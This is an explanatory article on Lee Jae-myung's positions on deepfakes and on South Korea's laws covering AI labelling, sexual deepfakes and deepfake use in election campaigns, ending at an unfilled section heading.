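# Lee Jae-myung and South Korea's laws on deepfakes in elections and sex crimes

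## What has Lee Jae-myung asked for on deepfakes?

Lee Jae-myung has been president of South Korea since 4 June 2025. He was mayor of Seongnam, a city just outside Seoul, from 2010 to 2018, and governor of the surrounding Gyeonggi Province from 2018 to 2021. He narrowly lost the presidential election in March 2022. He then led the Democratic Party from August 2022 to April 2025, except for a few weeks in mid-2024 when he stepped down to seek a second term as leader.

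Lee's Democratic Party is South Korea's main liberal party. It held the presidency when he first ran, went into opposition in May 2022 and returned to government when he became president. In between, the conservative People Power Party governed under Yoon Suk Yeol, who beat Lee in the 2022 election. The National Election Commission, an independent constitutional body, runs elections, interprets election law and enforces campaign rules.

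A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that it is hard to tell from a real recording. Sexual deepfakes of real people and fabricated clips of politicians have driven lawmaking in South Korea. Lee has called for action on both, and he was the subject of fabricated clips during the 2025 campaign.

### The pledge of December 2021

On 5 December 2021, three months before the election he lost, Lee posted a pledge on Facebook titled "Protecting the People from Deepfake Human Rights Violations". It was the twentieth in a series of small promises called "Small but Certain Happiness". The Asia Economy reporter Oh listed the pledge's contents in *Lee Jae-myung "Deepfake Human Rights Violations and Criminal Acts Must Be Strongly Addressed"*.

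Lee first promised to strengthen existing law so that severe penalties would apply to people who possess, buy or store malicious deepfake videos, as well as those who make and distribute them. His example was synthetic pornography of celebrities. Punishing possession is a large step because it treats the audience as part of the harm. It would also depend heavily on what counts as "malicious", and the pledge as Oh reported it had no test for malice. In August 2024, Lee told his party to work on a response, and the National Assembly made possession of sexual deepfakes a crime later that year.

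He also promised technology to identify fake videos, and education about deepfake fraud and how fakes spread. He proposed only stronger self-regulation for platform companies, with no legal duty or fine. Lee said that deepfakes were good for industrial development, and that malicious fakes should not run rampant in the coming election. Labels, which later became his main theme, are not in Oh's list.

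### AI Yoon and AI Lee

The next day Yoon's campaign unveiled a deepfake of its own candidate. Nam reported in The Korea Times that a video avatar named "AI Yoon Suk-yeol" asked the audience at the campaign's opening ceremony whether the likeness surprised them.

The Wall Street Journal's *These Campaigns Hope ‘Deepfake’ Candidates Help Get Out the Vote* (2022) describes how Yoon's campaign made AI Yoon. Yoon spent two days in a studio reading about 3,000 sentences in front of a green screen, while a camera captured his blinks, lip movements and expressions. Software from DeepBrain AI, a Seoul company, could then use the recordings to generate video of him saying nearly anything. Staff picked a question from a voter, wrote an answer and released the clip, which was usually 30 seconds or less. The first clips, released in January 2022, were earnest and flopped, so the team switched to jokes.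 Asked whether he would save President Moon Jae-in or Lee from drowning, AI Yoon replied that he would cheer them both on from far away.

The Democratic Party immediately said Yoon should "stop hiding behind his avatar", according to Nam's report, and party officials called the deepfake fraudulent and a threat to democracy. Lee's campaign used the phrase "digital authoritarianism", according to an essay by Dongwoo Kim for the Korea Economic Institute. The campaign then launched an avatar of Lee, "AI Jae-ming", which presented 226 locally targeted pledges. None of these accounts attributes the attacks to Lee himself.

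The party justified treating the two differently by telling The Wall Street Journal that Lee's avatar drew on real footage of things Lee had said, such as his pledges and slogans, whereas Yoon's computer-generated remarks "purposefully hid Mr. Yoon's flaws".

The party's objection was partly right. AI Yoon did deliver lines that Yoon had never spoken, and his team openly used it to repair his image. The head of the team wanted voters to see a human side of Yoon instead of the stern man on television. One 23-year-old student told the Journal that he had at first taken the avatar for the real Yoon, and that he now found it more likable than the candidate. Ko Sam-seog, a former member of the broadcasting regulator who had worked for three liberal presidents, made the objection better than the party did. He wrote in a post that Nam quoted that even a small company interviews applicants to see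 how they speak and write, and that a presidential candidate who sends an avatar is offering voters something close to a fake.

But AI Yoon was also built from real footage, which Yoon had recorded for the purpose, so the two avatars do not differ in their source material. Critics noticed that AI Yoon never shook its head from side to side, a habit for which people mocked the real Yoon. The Journal attributes this to the software, which could not reproduce the movement, rather than to concealment. Ko's point about interviews is an objection to any avatar, including one that recites 226 local pledges without a stumble. The campaign hardly needed AI if AI Jae-ming only replayed clips of Lee. If it generated new speech, it showed Lee saying things he had not said, as AI Yoon did with Yoon, even if the words came from Lee's platform.

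The remaining difference is that Lee's avatar kept to policy, while Yoon's told jokes and insulted opponents. That might be a reason to prefer Lee's campaign, but it does not make Yoon's fraudulent, especially since his avatar introduced itself as AI. The National Election Commission did not distinguish between the two kinds of script in January 2022, when it allowed AI candidates on condition that every clip carried a label.

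Lee's own pledge is easier to defend after the episode than his party's rhetoric. He had asked for malicious deepfakes to be punished, and a candidate who commissions a deepfake of himself is not obviously a victim. But the pledge did not cover deepfakes that their subject had approved and that might still mislead voters. Labels are the natural remedy for those, and Lee was asking for them by 2026.

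### What he asked for as president

On 16 July 2026, Lee questioned the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission, the media regulator, about deepfakes while taking reports from ministries and agencies at the Blue House, the presidential office. According to the Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports* (2026), he said AI footage now looks so real that without a clear label people will take it as evidence that something happened. He said this risk had already become a reality.

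Lee's complaint was about the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, which his government had inherited. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 (The Asia Business Daily, *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*), when Lee was leader of the opposition. It took effect on 22 January 2026, seven months into his presidency.

According to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, Article 31 of the Act requires a business that offers a generative AI service to tell users in advance that the service runs on AI. The business must also mark the output as AI-generated, either in a way people can perceive or in a machine-readable form accompanied by a notice. The rule is stricter for deepfakes, which must carry a label that users can clearly recognise. Under the science ministry's guidelines, a hidden watermark is not enough for a deepfake, and a video needs a visible mark,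 such as a logo, for its full running time. Artistic works may carry the notice somewhere less obtrusive. Audio needs only a spoken notice at the start, so anyone can remove it by trimming the first few seconds.

All of these rules apply to companies that develop AI systems or build services on them, including foreign providers with users in Korea, but not to the people who use the tools. Shin & Kim gives the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. The YouTuber counts as a user, so the Act does not require them to label the videos.

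A company that breaks the labelling duty can be fined up to 30 million won, but the ministry has suspended investigations and fines for at least a year from the start of the Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled*. The earliest date for a penalty is therefore January 2027. Lee used the case of a woman's face placed on explicit material to point out that such material, if unlabelled, breaks the AI rules as well as the criminal law, yet enforcement is on hold and the fine is small. He was right about both, but a higher fine or an earlier start would not affect a man who makes such an image with somebody else's app, because the Act regulates the app's provider and only criminal law applies to him.

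Lee came closer to the actual gap in the law when he asked whether the labelling duty applies to someone who reuses only the unlabelled portions of an AI-marked video. An official answered that the Act does not cover individual users and distributors on platforms such as YouTube. It also does not cover someone who crops out or erases a logo. This is easy to do, and Digital Today found instructions for removing watermarks circulating on social media and YouTube, some using tools built into Windows and Mac computers.

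The session then turned to foreign platforms. Members of a public panel told Lee that victims of deepfakes continue to suffer as posts spread through portals, YouTube and X, and that deletion of reported posts is extremely rare. The Asia Business Daily's account includes no figures to support this. Lee said Korean portals block a post when a victim complains and hear the appeal afterwards, while overseas platforms do not properly carry out identity checks and takedowns. When the regulator cited trade issues, technical workarounds and a limited budget, Lee replied, "That does not mean we can simply do nothing."

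### The bills on people who remove labels

When Lee pressed the regulator about people who strip labels, it told him that a bill was before the National Assembly. He said that watching the Assembly was not enough and that the regulator should set a direction and seek lawmakers' cooperation.

There were several bills, and the government was already behind schedule. In December 2025 Prime Minister Kim Min-seok had announced a plan to amend the Information and Communications Network Act, the main statute on online content, in early 2026. Under the plan, described in the Asia Business Daily's *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads... Introducing 'AI-Generated Content Labeling System'*, people who post AI content would have to declare it, probably by ticking a box at upload. Platforms would have to tell them about this duty, and nobody would be allowed to remove or damage a label. Advertisements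 with fake doctors had prompted the plan, and officials left it to the Assembly to decide whether the rules should extend to deepfakes in general.

Lawmakers from both main parties had sponsored such bills. In January 2026, Jo In-cheol of the Democratic Party proposed one that would also require platforms to maintain the labels, as The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jo Incheol* reported. Digital Today reported that the bill included administrative fines of up to 10 million won. Kim Dae-sik of the People Power Party instead proposed amending the AI Basic Act, with criminal penalties that include a fine of up to 20 million won for damaging, forging or altering a label. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels* (2026) records another bill, from 18 June.

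The two parties agree that removing a label should be an offence, but they have proposed different statutes and penalties. The Korea Internet Corporations Association, an industry group, objects to holding platforms responsible for what users do to labels. Some lawmakers have meanwhile tried to lighten the original labelling duty. A Democratic Party bill of 8 July would exempt work in which AI only generates a background or corrects colours, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

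None of the label-removal bills appears to have become law by mid-November 2026, so the gap Lee had complained about remained four months after he told the regulator to stop waiting for the Assembly. At a seminar on 16 November, the technology lawyer Park Ji-yeon said that social media and streaming platforms still had no clear duty to keep labels in place, and recommended a separate law to create one. The ZDNet Korea article *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야"* (홍, 2026) also reported that the science ministry would take its own proposals for reforming the AI Basic Act to a public hearing in December.

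### The false-information amendment

Lee's government moved much faster on a broader and more contentious measure. On 24 December 2025, the National Assembly voted 170 to 3 to amend the Network Act to target "false and manipulated information", with many opposition lawmakers boycotting the vote, according to DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026). The cabinet approved the amendment's promulgation six days later, and it took effect on 7 July 2026.

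Under the amendment, a court can order a news organisation or an influencer to pay up to five times the proven loss. JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026) says the defendant must have circulated the material for profit or with intent to cause harm. Large platforms must delete or block such material. The law is not specific to deepfakes and can apply to a typed rumour as readily as a synthetic video, because the test is falsity and motive, regardless of whether AI was used.

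Lee had called for tougher treatment a month before the law took effect, at a press conference on his first year in office. He said that the press deserves protection, but that people who deliberately manufacture false information to sway voters are destroying the constitutional order and seldom face consequences. He added that putting a claim in quotation marks does not excuse the outlet that prints it, 곽 (2026) reported in *李대통령 "가짜뉴스, 일상적 민주주의 위협 요소"*. At the July session, he told the media regulator to act against those who use false information for private gain, political attack or social division, 최 (2026) reported in *李대통령 “첨단산업 성과 나오고 있어…허위조작정보엔 철저한 대응”*. On 27 July, three weeks after the law took effect, he again promised a firm response, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *[속보] 李대통령 "정통망법 시행 초기…허위조작 정보 단호히 대응"* (2026).

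The free-speech objection began inside the National Assembly, where the chief expert of the science and broadcasting committee warned in December 2025 that banning information merely because it is false, even when it infringes nobody's concrete rights, could restrict expression too far. The expert also doubted whether heavy damages on top of criminal penalties would be proportionate. The Asia Business Daily's *Amended ICT Network Act Infringes on Freedom of Expression* published these warnings after the law had taken effect. The People Power Party called the amendment unconstitutional on its first day and promised a constitutional complaint and a rewrite, according to 박 (2026) in *국힘, 개정 정보통신망법 총공세…“헌법소원 청구·재개정 추진”*. The Constitutional Court has not yet ruled on the merits. On 21 July it dismissed an individual lawyer's complaint for failing to meet the filing requirements, 홍 (2026) reported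 in *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하*.

The law professor Park (2026), in *[ON FAKE NEWS] Paradox of democracy*, offers the most useful version of the objection because he accepts robust measures against fraud, commercial deception and violations of individual rights, and counts deepfake crimes among the serious social problems. He worries about political speech, where whether a policy has succeeded or an election system is fair is a matter of judgement, and where a government can mistake criticism for misinformation. On that view, deepfakes are the easy part of the problem, because whether a politician spoke the words in a clip is a question of fact that can usually be answered. Lee's talk of people who distort voters' judgement extends well beyond such clips, to the kind of political speech Park worries about.

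By 8 September, only one of the nine large platforms the regulator had designated, the forum site DC Inside, had filed its required policy for handling false information. The regulator's chairman told lawmakers that he had no way to compel the others, according to 서 (2026), in *과방위, 플랫폼·티빙·AI 현안 점검…이진숙 '회피 결의안' 공방도*.

### What has changed since 2021

Lee has never asked for a ban on the technology. In 2021 he praised its value to industry, and in July 2026 he was still telling officials that South Korea could lead in AI. From the start he has wanted the law to cover more people than the maker of a fake, first those who keep or buy it and later those who pass it on without its label. His position has changed most on platforms. As a candidate he was content to let them regulate themselves, but as president he wants the state to make them act. The missing filings suggest that the state still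 depends heavily on their goodwill. His 2021 pledge was mainly about people whose faces end up in pornography, but by 2026 he was also speaking of damage to the constitutional order, which is much harder to turn into a narrow law.

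## What did the 2024 law on sexual deepfakes change, and what was Lee's part in it?

Making or distributing sexual deepfakes against the subject's will was already a crime in South Korea when a crisis over them broke out in August 2024. The offence is in the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes (the sexual crimes act). From June 2020, offenders faced up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, and up to seven years in prison if they acted for profit, according to Oh's *Face Synthesis 'Deepfake' Video Crimes Punishable by Up to 5 Years Imprisonment*.

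The offence had two large gaps. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Rush to Propose Multiple Legislations*, making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it. People who only bought, kept or watched sexual deepfakes of adults broke no law.

### The crisis of August 2024

Public alarm began with a Telegram chatroom that had been running since 2020 and had about 1,200 participants. Its members shared sexual deepfakes of more than 30 women at Inha University in Incheon, along with the women's phone numbers and addresses. The Korea Herald article *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn as digital sex crime surges* (Lee Jung-joo, 2024) reported that journalists then found similar rooms for other universities, for middle and high schools and for military units. One channel, with about 133,400 subscribers, made explicit images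 from photos that users sent in. The subscriber count is a poor measure of how many South Koreans took part, since subscribers may live abroad or may never have sent a photo.

Lists of schools with supposed victims spread on social media, and many girls took down their own pictures. Nobody has formally verified the lists, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. But the Education Ministry counted 617 victims between January and 6 September 2024, including 588 students and 27 teachers, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi Province.

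By the end of July, police had recorded 297 sexual deepfake cases and identified 178 suspects, most of whom (131) were minors. By late September, they had recorded 812 cases and made 387 arrests, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

Most of the victims were young too, and nearly all were female. The national support centre helped 1,807 victims of sexual deepfakes in 2024, of whom 97% were women or girls. 백 and 박 report that 46.4% were teenagers or younger children and another 45.9% were in their twenties.

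### Who did what

Lee was leader of the opposition and ill with COVID-19 when he told the Democratic Party to devise countermeasures against sexual deepfakes. On 27 August the party said he had called for protection for victims and stronger penalties for creating and distributing them. His instruction led to a special committee under the lawmaker Chu Mi-ae, with members from several of the Assembly's standing committees.

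The committee was too slow to be the main source of the law that passed in September. By the time it held its launch ceremony on 19 September, one week before the vote, the standing committees were already moving faster. Its secretary, Kim Han-gyu, told reporters that day that it would prepare its own package, which might pass in November, and that finishing in September looked unrealistic, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party Deepfake Special Committee to Promote Party Policy*.

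Members of both parties had introduced 28 bills on deepfakes in a little over a week. Kim Yong-min and Hwang Myung-sun of the Democratic Party each proposed a maximum of three years in prison or a 30 million won fine for anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches sexual deepfakes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and opposition parties 'draw the sword' against deepfake sex crimes*. The Assembly enacted those penalties. Go Dong-jin of the People Power Party proposed punishing people who made deepfakes with no plan to distribute them, as well as viewers and owners who damaged the subject's reputation. His party colleague Cho Eun-hee wrote a bill to extend undercover investigations to crimes against adults.

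Yoon's government ran the criminal investigation. On 27 August, Yoon ordered the authorities to track down offenders, and the national police announced a seven-month crackdown. Chu accused Yoon's government of neglecting the problem, saying that Han Dong-hoon had disbanded a Justice Ministry team on sex crimes when he was its justice minister.

Lee therefore contributed to the law, but indirectly. He made sexual deepfakes a priority for the Assembly's largest party, and Kim Han-gyu, who ran his committee's daily business, also sponsored a bill to punish viewers. But Lee's August statement, as the party relayed it, dealt with people who make and distribute deepfakes. The most novel part of the law, the offence for viewers, came from other lawmakers.

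### What the September revision changed

The National Assembly passed the revision on 26 September 2024 by 241 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The cabinet approved it on 10 October, and it took effect on 16 October.

The 2024 law raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing a sexual deepfake from five years to seven. The Star's *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) notes that the new maximum applies whatever the maker intended. This probably matters more than the two extra years. If a student makes explicit images of a classmate and keeps them on his phone, prosecutors no longer have to prove that he meant to show them to anyone.

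The new offence is in Article 14-2(4), which the Supreme Court set out in a judgment of 30 April 2026 (대법원 (2026)). It applies to anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches material made by editing, combining or processing a photo, video or recording of a person's face, body or voice against that person's will. The material must be in a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The article also covers edits that the subject accepted at the time but never agreed to have distributed.

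The definition does not mention AI, and the result need not look real, so even a crude cut-and-paste fake counts. That makes sense, because crude fakes can also cause harm. A woman whose fake nudes circulated among dozens of people on Telegram told the Associated Press that they were very badly made and that she was still in treatment three years later.

Some abuse still falls outside the article. 백 and 박 describe posts that put a woman's ordinary photo and personal details beside a sex video of someone else, so that viewers take her for the person in the video. Nobody has edited her image, so the article does not apply. They also warn that the article may not cover an AI-generated picture made to resemble a particular person without using an original photo or video of them. That gap could grow as image generators improve.

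### The word "knowingly"

News reports from the week of the vote disagree about whether a person must know what they are watching to be punished. The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment* reported that the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee added the word "knowingly" on 25 September to protect people who had stored or viewed a sexual deepfake without realising it. *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), a Korea Herald report from the day of the vote carried by 다음뉴스, described that protection as part of the law.

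The Assembly adopted an amendment from opposition lawmakers to delete the word "knowingly", The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reported. The word is also missing from the Supreme Court's account of the article. Supporters of the word feared that the law would otherwise punish someone who had saved a file without knowing what it was. Opponents argued that it clashed with the existing legal system and its terminology. Korean criminal law generally requires intent already, so writing "knowingly" into one offence could suggest that related offences do not require it.

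The Supreme Court's judgment suggests that people can't be punished if they did not know that a video was a deepfake, although the Asia Business Daily concluded that they now could be. In that case, the defendant had put a university classmate's face on a picture of a topless stranger in 2019, and had saved 195 sexual deepfakes by the end of 2020. Investigators seized them on 16 December 2024, two months after possession became a crime. An appeal court acquitted the defendant of possessing them, because the defendant had done nothing new to keep the files during those two months.

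The Supreme Court overturned that acquittal and sent the case back. It treated possession as a continuing offence that begins when a person holds a file knowing what it is and ends when they no longer control it. Possession before 16 October 2024 is not punishable, but keeping the files after that date is a crime.

Prosecutors must therefore prove that the defendant controlled the material and knew what it was, but not that they had a motive or planned to share it. Someone who unknowingly receives a sexual deepfake is probably not liable until they learn what it is, at which point they should delete it. The judgment concerned possession, so the court did not have to decide what a viewer must know to be guilty, but the same requirement would probably apply.

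In 2021, Lee pledged to punish people who possess, buy or store malicious deepfakes. The 2024 law also punishes watching, which was not in the pledge as Oh reported it. But it replaces the vague idea of malice and covers only sexual material that the subject did not agree to, so it does not apply to a malicious fake of a politician taking a bribe.

### Undercover investigations

Police could already go undercover to investigate digital sex crimes against children. On 14 November 2024 the Assembly extended this power to crimes against adults, with 272 of the 273 members present voting in favour. A prosecutor must request each operation and a court must approve it, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults*. The Assembly also voted that day to let the police ask the media regulator to have sexual deepfakes deleted.

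A recent case shows why investigators wanted the power. In December 2025 police in Busan got a court's permission to use a false identity in a Telegram room where sexual deepfakes circulated (채, 2026, *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속*). The trail led to a serving police officer in Seoul, who would have been hard to find from outside the room, and they arrested him on 16 September 2026. Police say that he made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew and had about 5,600 illegal files, roughly 2,600 of them deepfakes (Jung Da-hyun, 2026, *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*).

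### What has happened since

Police received 964 reports of sexual deepfakes in 2024, up from 180 in 2023. In their 2025 crackdown, they detected 1,553 deepfake offences, 35.2% of all the online sex crimes they found, according to Jung Min-ho (2026) in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. They caught 3,557 people for online sex crimes of all kinds, including deepfakes.

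The latest total is similar. Police caught 3,430 people in 3,267 cases between 17 November 2025 and 31 October 2026, according to 이데일리's *`아동성착취물 2000개` 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026). The figure again covers all online sexual violence, including child abuse material and secret filming. 서울신문's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대…해외 서버·SNS 유포망 집중 수사* (2026) reported that 46.9% of the 1,506 suspects in the first six months of that period were teenagers.

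These totals don't show how often police use the new offence, because they combine people who ran distribution networks with people who bought, kept or watched the material, as the breakdown in 장 (2026), *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, shows. No prosecution solely for possessing or watching an adult deepfake appears to have been reported. In both the Supreme Court case and the Seoul officer's case, the possession charge accompanied charges of making and distributing.

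The numbers of victims and videos have not fallen. The national support centre recorded 3,052 digital sex crime victims aged 19 or younger in 2025, the first time the number had passed 3,000 (Jung Min-ho, *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, 2026). More than 17,000 sexual deepfake videos were awaiting review by a media regulator as of August 2026, already above the figure for all of 2025 (The Korea Herald, *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure*, 2026).

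The law may have deterred some people even though reports have risen. Reports go up when there are more offences, but also when victims hear that police will take them seriously and when more officers are looking for offences. AI tools have also become better and easier to use since 2024, so the numbers might have risen further without the law. People who stop watching sexual deepfakes because they fear prison don't appear in the statistics. Judging deterrence would require separate counts for each offence and a regular anonymous survey asking people what they have made or watched.

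### The objections

Viewing is hard to prove because a clip played inside a Telegram channel may leave little on the phone, whereas a saved file can be seized. If police can usually prove viewing only against people they have already caught for something worse, the offence will add to those people's charges but rarely lead to charges against ordinary viewers.

The best reply is that the audience creates the demand. The Constitutional Court used this reasoning on 24 June 2026, when it unanimously upheld the penalties for virtual child abuse material, including at least one year in prison for possession. 박 (2026) reported in *헌재 "'가상 아동 성착취물'도 징역 5년 이상, 합헌* that the court found possession encourages supply and is likely to lead to further distribution. The court also said that AI now lets anyone produce such images with a simple command. The cases involved sexual comics with child characters,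 so the ruling does not settle a challenge to the law on adult deepfakes. But that law should be easier to defend, because it protects real people and sets no minimum sentence. The demand argument justifies the offence but does not make viewing easier to prove.

Critics also say that courts are too lenient. Of 87 people indicted for deepfake crimes between 2021 and 2024, fewer than a third went to prison, and nearly 60% received suspended terms, fines or acquittals, according to ABC News, citing a lawmaker's office. Judges often reduced sentences for first offenders and for people who showed remorse. All of these cases predate the new law, but they suggest that raising the maximum from five years to seven will change little by itself, because judges can still suspend sentences.

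Many cases never reach a judge. Minji Kim found in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* that police suspended 38.2% of their sexual deepfake investigations in 2023, compared with 10.9% for all digital sex crimes. Kim also notes that some children decide not to report when they learn that police will notify their parents. The Seoul officer's earlier case, for a similar offence, did reach prosecutors, but they let him off without a trial and he joined the police afterwards, according to 이데일리's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026). Detecting offenders and following up on cases more reliably would probably do more than longer sentences.

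Prison terms are an especially poor fit for the youngest offenders. In July 2026, police in Gyeonggi dealt with eight boys who had made and shared sexual deepfakes of girls at their middle school, with ten victims. Four of the boys were under 14, too young for criminal punishment, and went to juvenile court, 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reported.

Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said in October 2024 that many teenage offenders did not realise they were committing a crime, which would make education the obvious answer. 백 and 박 doubt this, citing a December 2024 Education Ministry survey as evidence that teenagers know these acts are crimes and understand how they harm victims. They want lessons to treat pupils as bystanders who can step in, instead of as future offenders or victims. The survey came out after months of news coverage, so Han may have been right about what teenagers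 knew that summer. Either way, more lessons on what the law says are unlikely to help much now.

Foreign platforms are the hardest problem. Telegram promised South Korea's regulator in September 2024 that it would not tolerate illegal deepfakes, and Yoon's government planned that November to make platforms remove them within 24 hours of a request. But in July 2026 Lee complained that overseas platforms still did not take posts down properly. At an Amnesty International Korea forum the following month, police and other officials said these platforms and easy-to-use AI tools were making it harder to remove deepfakes and punish offenders.

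On 20 August 2026 the Assembly passed a law that partly addresses this. According to the Justice Ministry's announcement, prosecutors will be able to ask a court to confiscate the proceeds of digital sex crimes even when the offender is abroad or unidentified and they cannot bring a case. That could hurt people who run paid channels from overseas. It will not get the images removed, and it will not affect a boy who makes sexual deepfakes of his classmates without earning money from them.

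## What do the election rules forbid campaigns and voters to do with AI?

Nobody may use a deepfake to campaign in the last 90 days before a South Korean election. The ban, in Article 82-8(1) of the Public Official Election Act, applies to a voter who posts a flattering deepfake of a candidate as well as to a campaign that fabricates a scandal about an opponent. Labelling either one as AI-generated does not make it legal. The rule was much looser when Lee first ran for president.

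### From labels to a ban

The National Election Commission announced its first standard for deepfakes on 12 January 2022, when a Lee chatbot and the Yoon avatar were already in use. 김 reported in the legal newspaper 한국법률일보 that campaigns could use deepfakes if they labelled them and the content was neither false nor defamatory. The commission's announcement also promised to interpret several other limits on campaign material narrowly, so that people could express political views as freely as possible.

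A few months later, around the local elections of June 2022, some People Power Party candidates used the avatar of Yoon, who was by then president, to make videos in which he seemed to endorse them. The commission could do little because the election law had no penalty for such clips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026).

A National Assembly committee on political reform discussed the problem in November 2023. Its members first leaned towards broadly allowing AI content if it was clearly labelled, and they discussed how AI might make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, a People Power Party member of the committee who now leads the party, objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and that the potential for abuse was great. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, his argument helped move the committee towards a ban.

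The parties were still divided on 24 November, and there was talk of dropping the bill. On 4 December a subcommittee unanimously approved a compromise. Its chair, Kim Young-bae of the Democratic Party, told reporters that the bill would ban all campaigning with deepfakes in the final 90 days before an election and allow labelled deepfakes at other times. Lawmakers had looked at bans of 60 days in California and 30 days in Texas, according to the Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. They took the 90-day period from an existing rule that stops lawmakers from holding meetings to report on their work shortly before an election.

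The Assembly passed the amendment on 20 December 2023, as the Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* reported. It took effect on 29 January 2024, about ten weeks before that year's general election.

Jang's point about definitions is a weaker reason for a ban than it seems, because a ban needs a definition too. Lawmakers had to decide which clips to forbid, and the commission has been explaining their wording ever since. But under the ban, no one has to show that a clip is false or harmful.

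Lee led the Democratic Party when its lawmakers supported the amendment, but none of these accounts describes him as playing a part in it. The People Power Party also supported it, and Jang argued for a ban. The ban is also much broader than Lee's 2021 pledge, which was about malicious deepfakes. Under the new rule, his own campaign's avatar would probably have been illegal in the last three months of the 2022 race.

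### What the ban covers

Article 82-8(1) of the Public Official Election Act forbids anyone to produce, edit, distribute, screen or post a deepfake for campaigning from 90 days before the vote until election day. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. By comparison, the maximum penalty under the act for illegal door-to-door canvassing is three years in prison or a fine of 6 million won.

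The rules make no exception for candidates or for consent, so a candidate who commissions an avatar of himself commits the same offence as a stranger who makes one without permission.

For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the 90 days began on 5 March. In its casebook for those elections, published that month, the commission told people to delete any deepfakes they had posted online before the period began. Someone who lawfully posted a labelled clip in January could therefore have broken the rules by leaving it online once the period began.

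The Act defines campaigning as trying to get someone elected or keep them from being elected. It excludes simple statements of opinion about an election and ordinary party activities. The Supreme Court judges the purpose of conduct objectively, from a voter's point of view, and more readily infers a campaign purpose as election day approaches. A clip can therefore count as campaigning even if nobody in it asks for a vote.

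This part of the definition seems to favour incumbents. In the final 90 days, lawmakers may still use deepfakes to report on their work to constituents online, by email or by text message, as long as the report does not turn into campaigning. A challenger with no record in office has no such work to report. If a supporter makes a deepfake about a lawmaker's achievements, the commission treats it as campaigning.

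The ban's reach depends mostly on the phrase "difficult to distinguish from reality". In April 2025, the commission told internet companies that voters should be able to tell intuitively, with common sense, that a clip is unreal. It added that even a slight possibility of mistaking it for a real one makes it illegal, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Under the casebook, it is no defence that a careful viewer, or one who knows about deepfakes, would have spotted the fake.

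This is a broad reading of the article. Almost any realistic clip could fool somebody who sees it briefly on a phone, so "difficult to distinguish" comes close to meaning "not obviously fake". But this reading does protect the voters who are easiest to deceive.

The clip must also be made with AI or similar technology. The commission does not count manual editing in programs such as Photoshop or Paint, although it may count work done with their AI features. Two identical fake photographs can therefore have different legal consequences, depending on the tool used. The ban does not cover text written by a chatbot or screenshots of that text.

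Each of the listed acts violates the law by itself. As the article is worded, a person who makes a deepfake for a campaign breaks the law even if they never publish it.

### Labels and false information

More than 90 days before an election, anyone who campaigns with a deepfake must clearly label it as virtual content made with AI, in the form the commission prescribes. Leaving out the label is punishable by a fine of up to 10 million won but no prison term, Lasse Schuldt explains in Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024).

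Under Article 250, it is a separate offence to publish falsehoods about a candidate or the candidate's close family in order to influence the result. This applies at any time and in any medium. The 2023 amendment added heavier penalties for doing this with a deepfake that lacks the required label.

| What the person does | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns with a deepfake, labelled or not | Final 90 days | Up to 7 years, or a fine of 10–50 million won |
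| Campaigns with an unlabelled deepfake | Earlier | Fine of up to 10 million won |
| Publishes a falsehood to help a candidate | Any time | Up to 5 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won |
| Does so with an unlabelled deepfake | Before the final 90 days | Up to 5 years, or a fine of up to 50 million won |
| Publishes a falsehood to defeat a candidate | Any time | Up to 7 years, or a fine of 5–30 million won |
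| Does so with an unlabelled deepfake | Before the final 90 days | Up to 7 years, or a fine of 10–50 million won |

The heavier offence raises the fines but not the maximum prison terms. It applies only when the label is missing, so a person who labels a deepfake and still uses it to spread a lie commits the ordinary false-information offence. 세계일보 reported on 3 December 2026 that the first case the commission referred under the heavier offence ended in a fine of 2 million won.

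### How the rules apply to four clips

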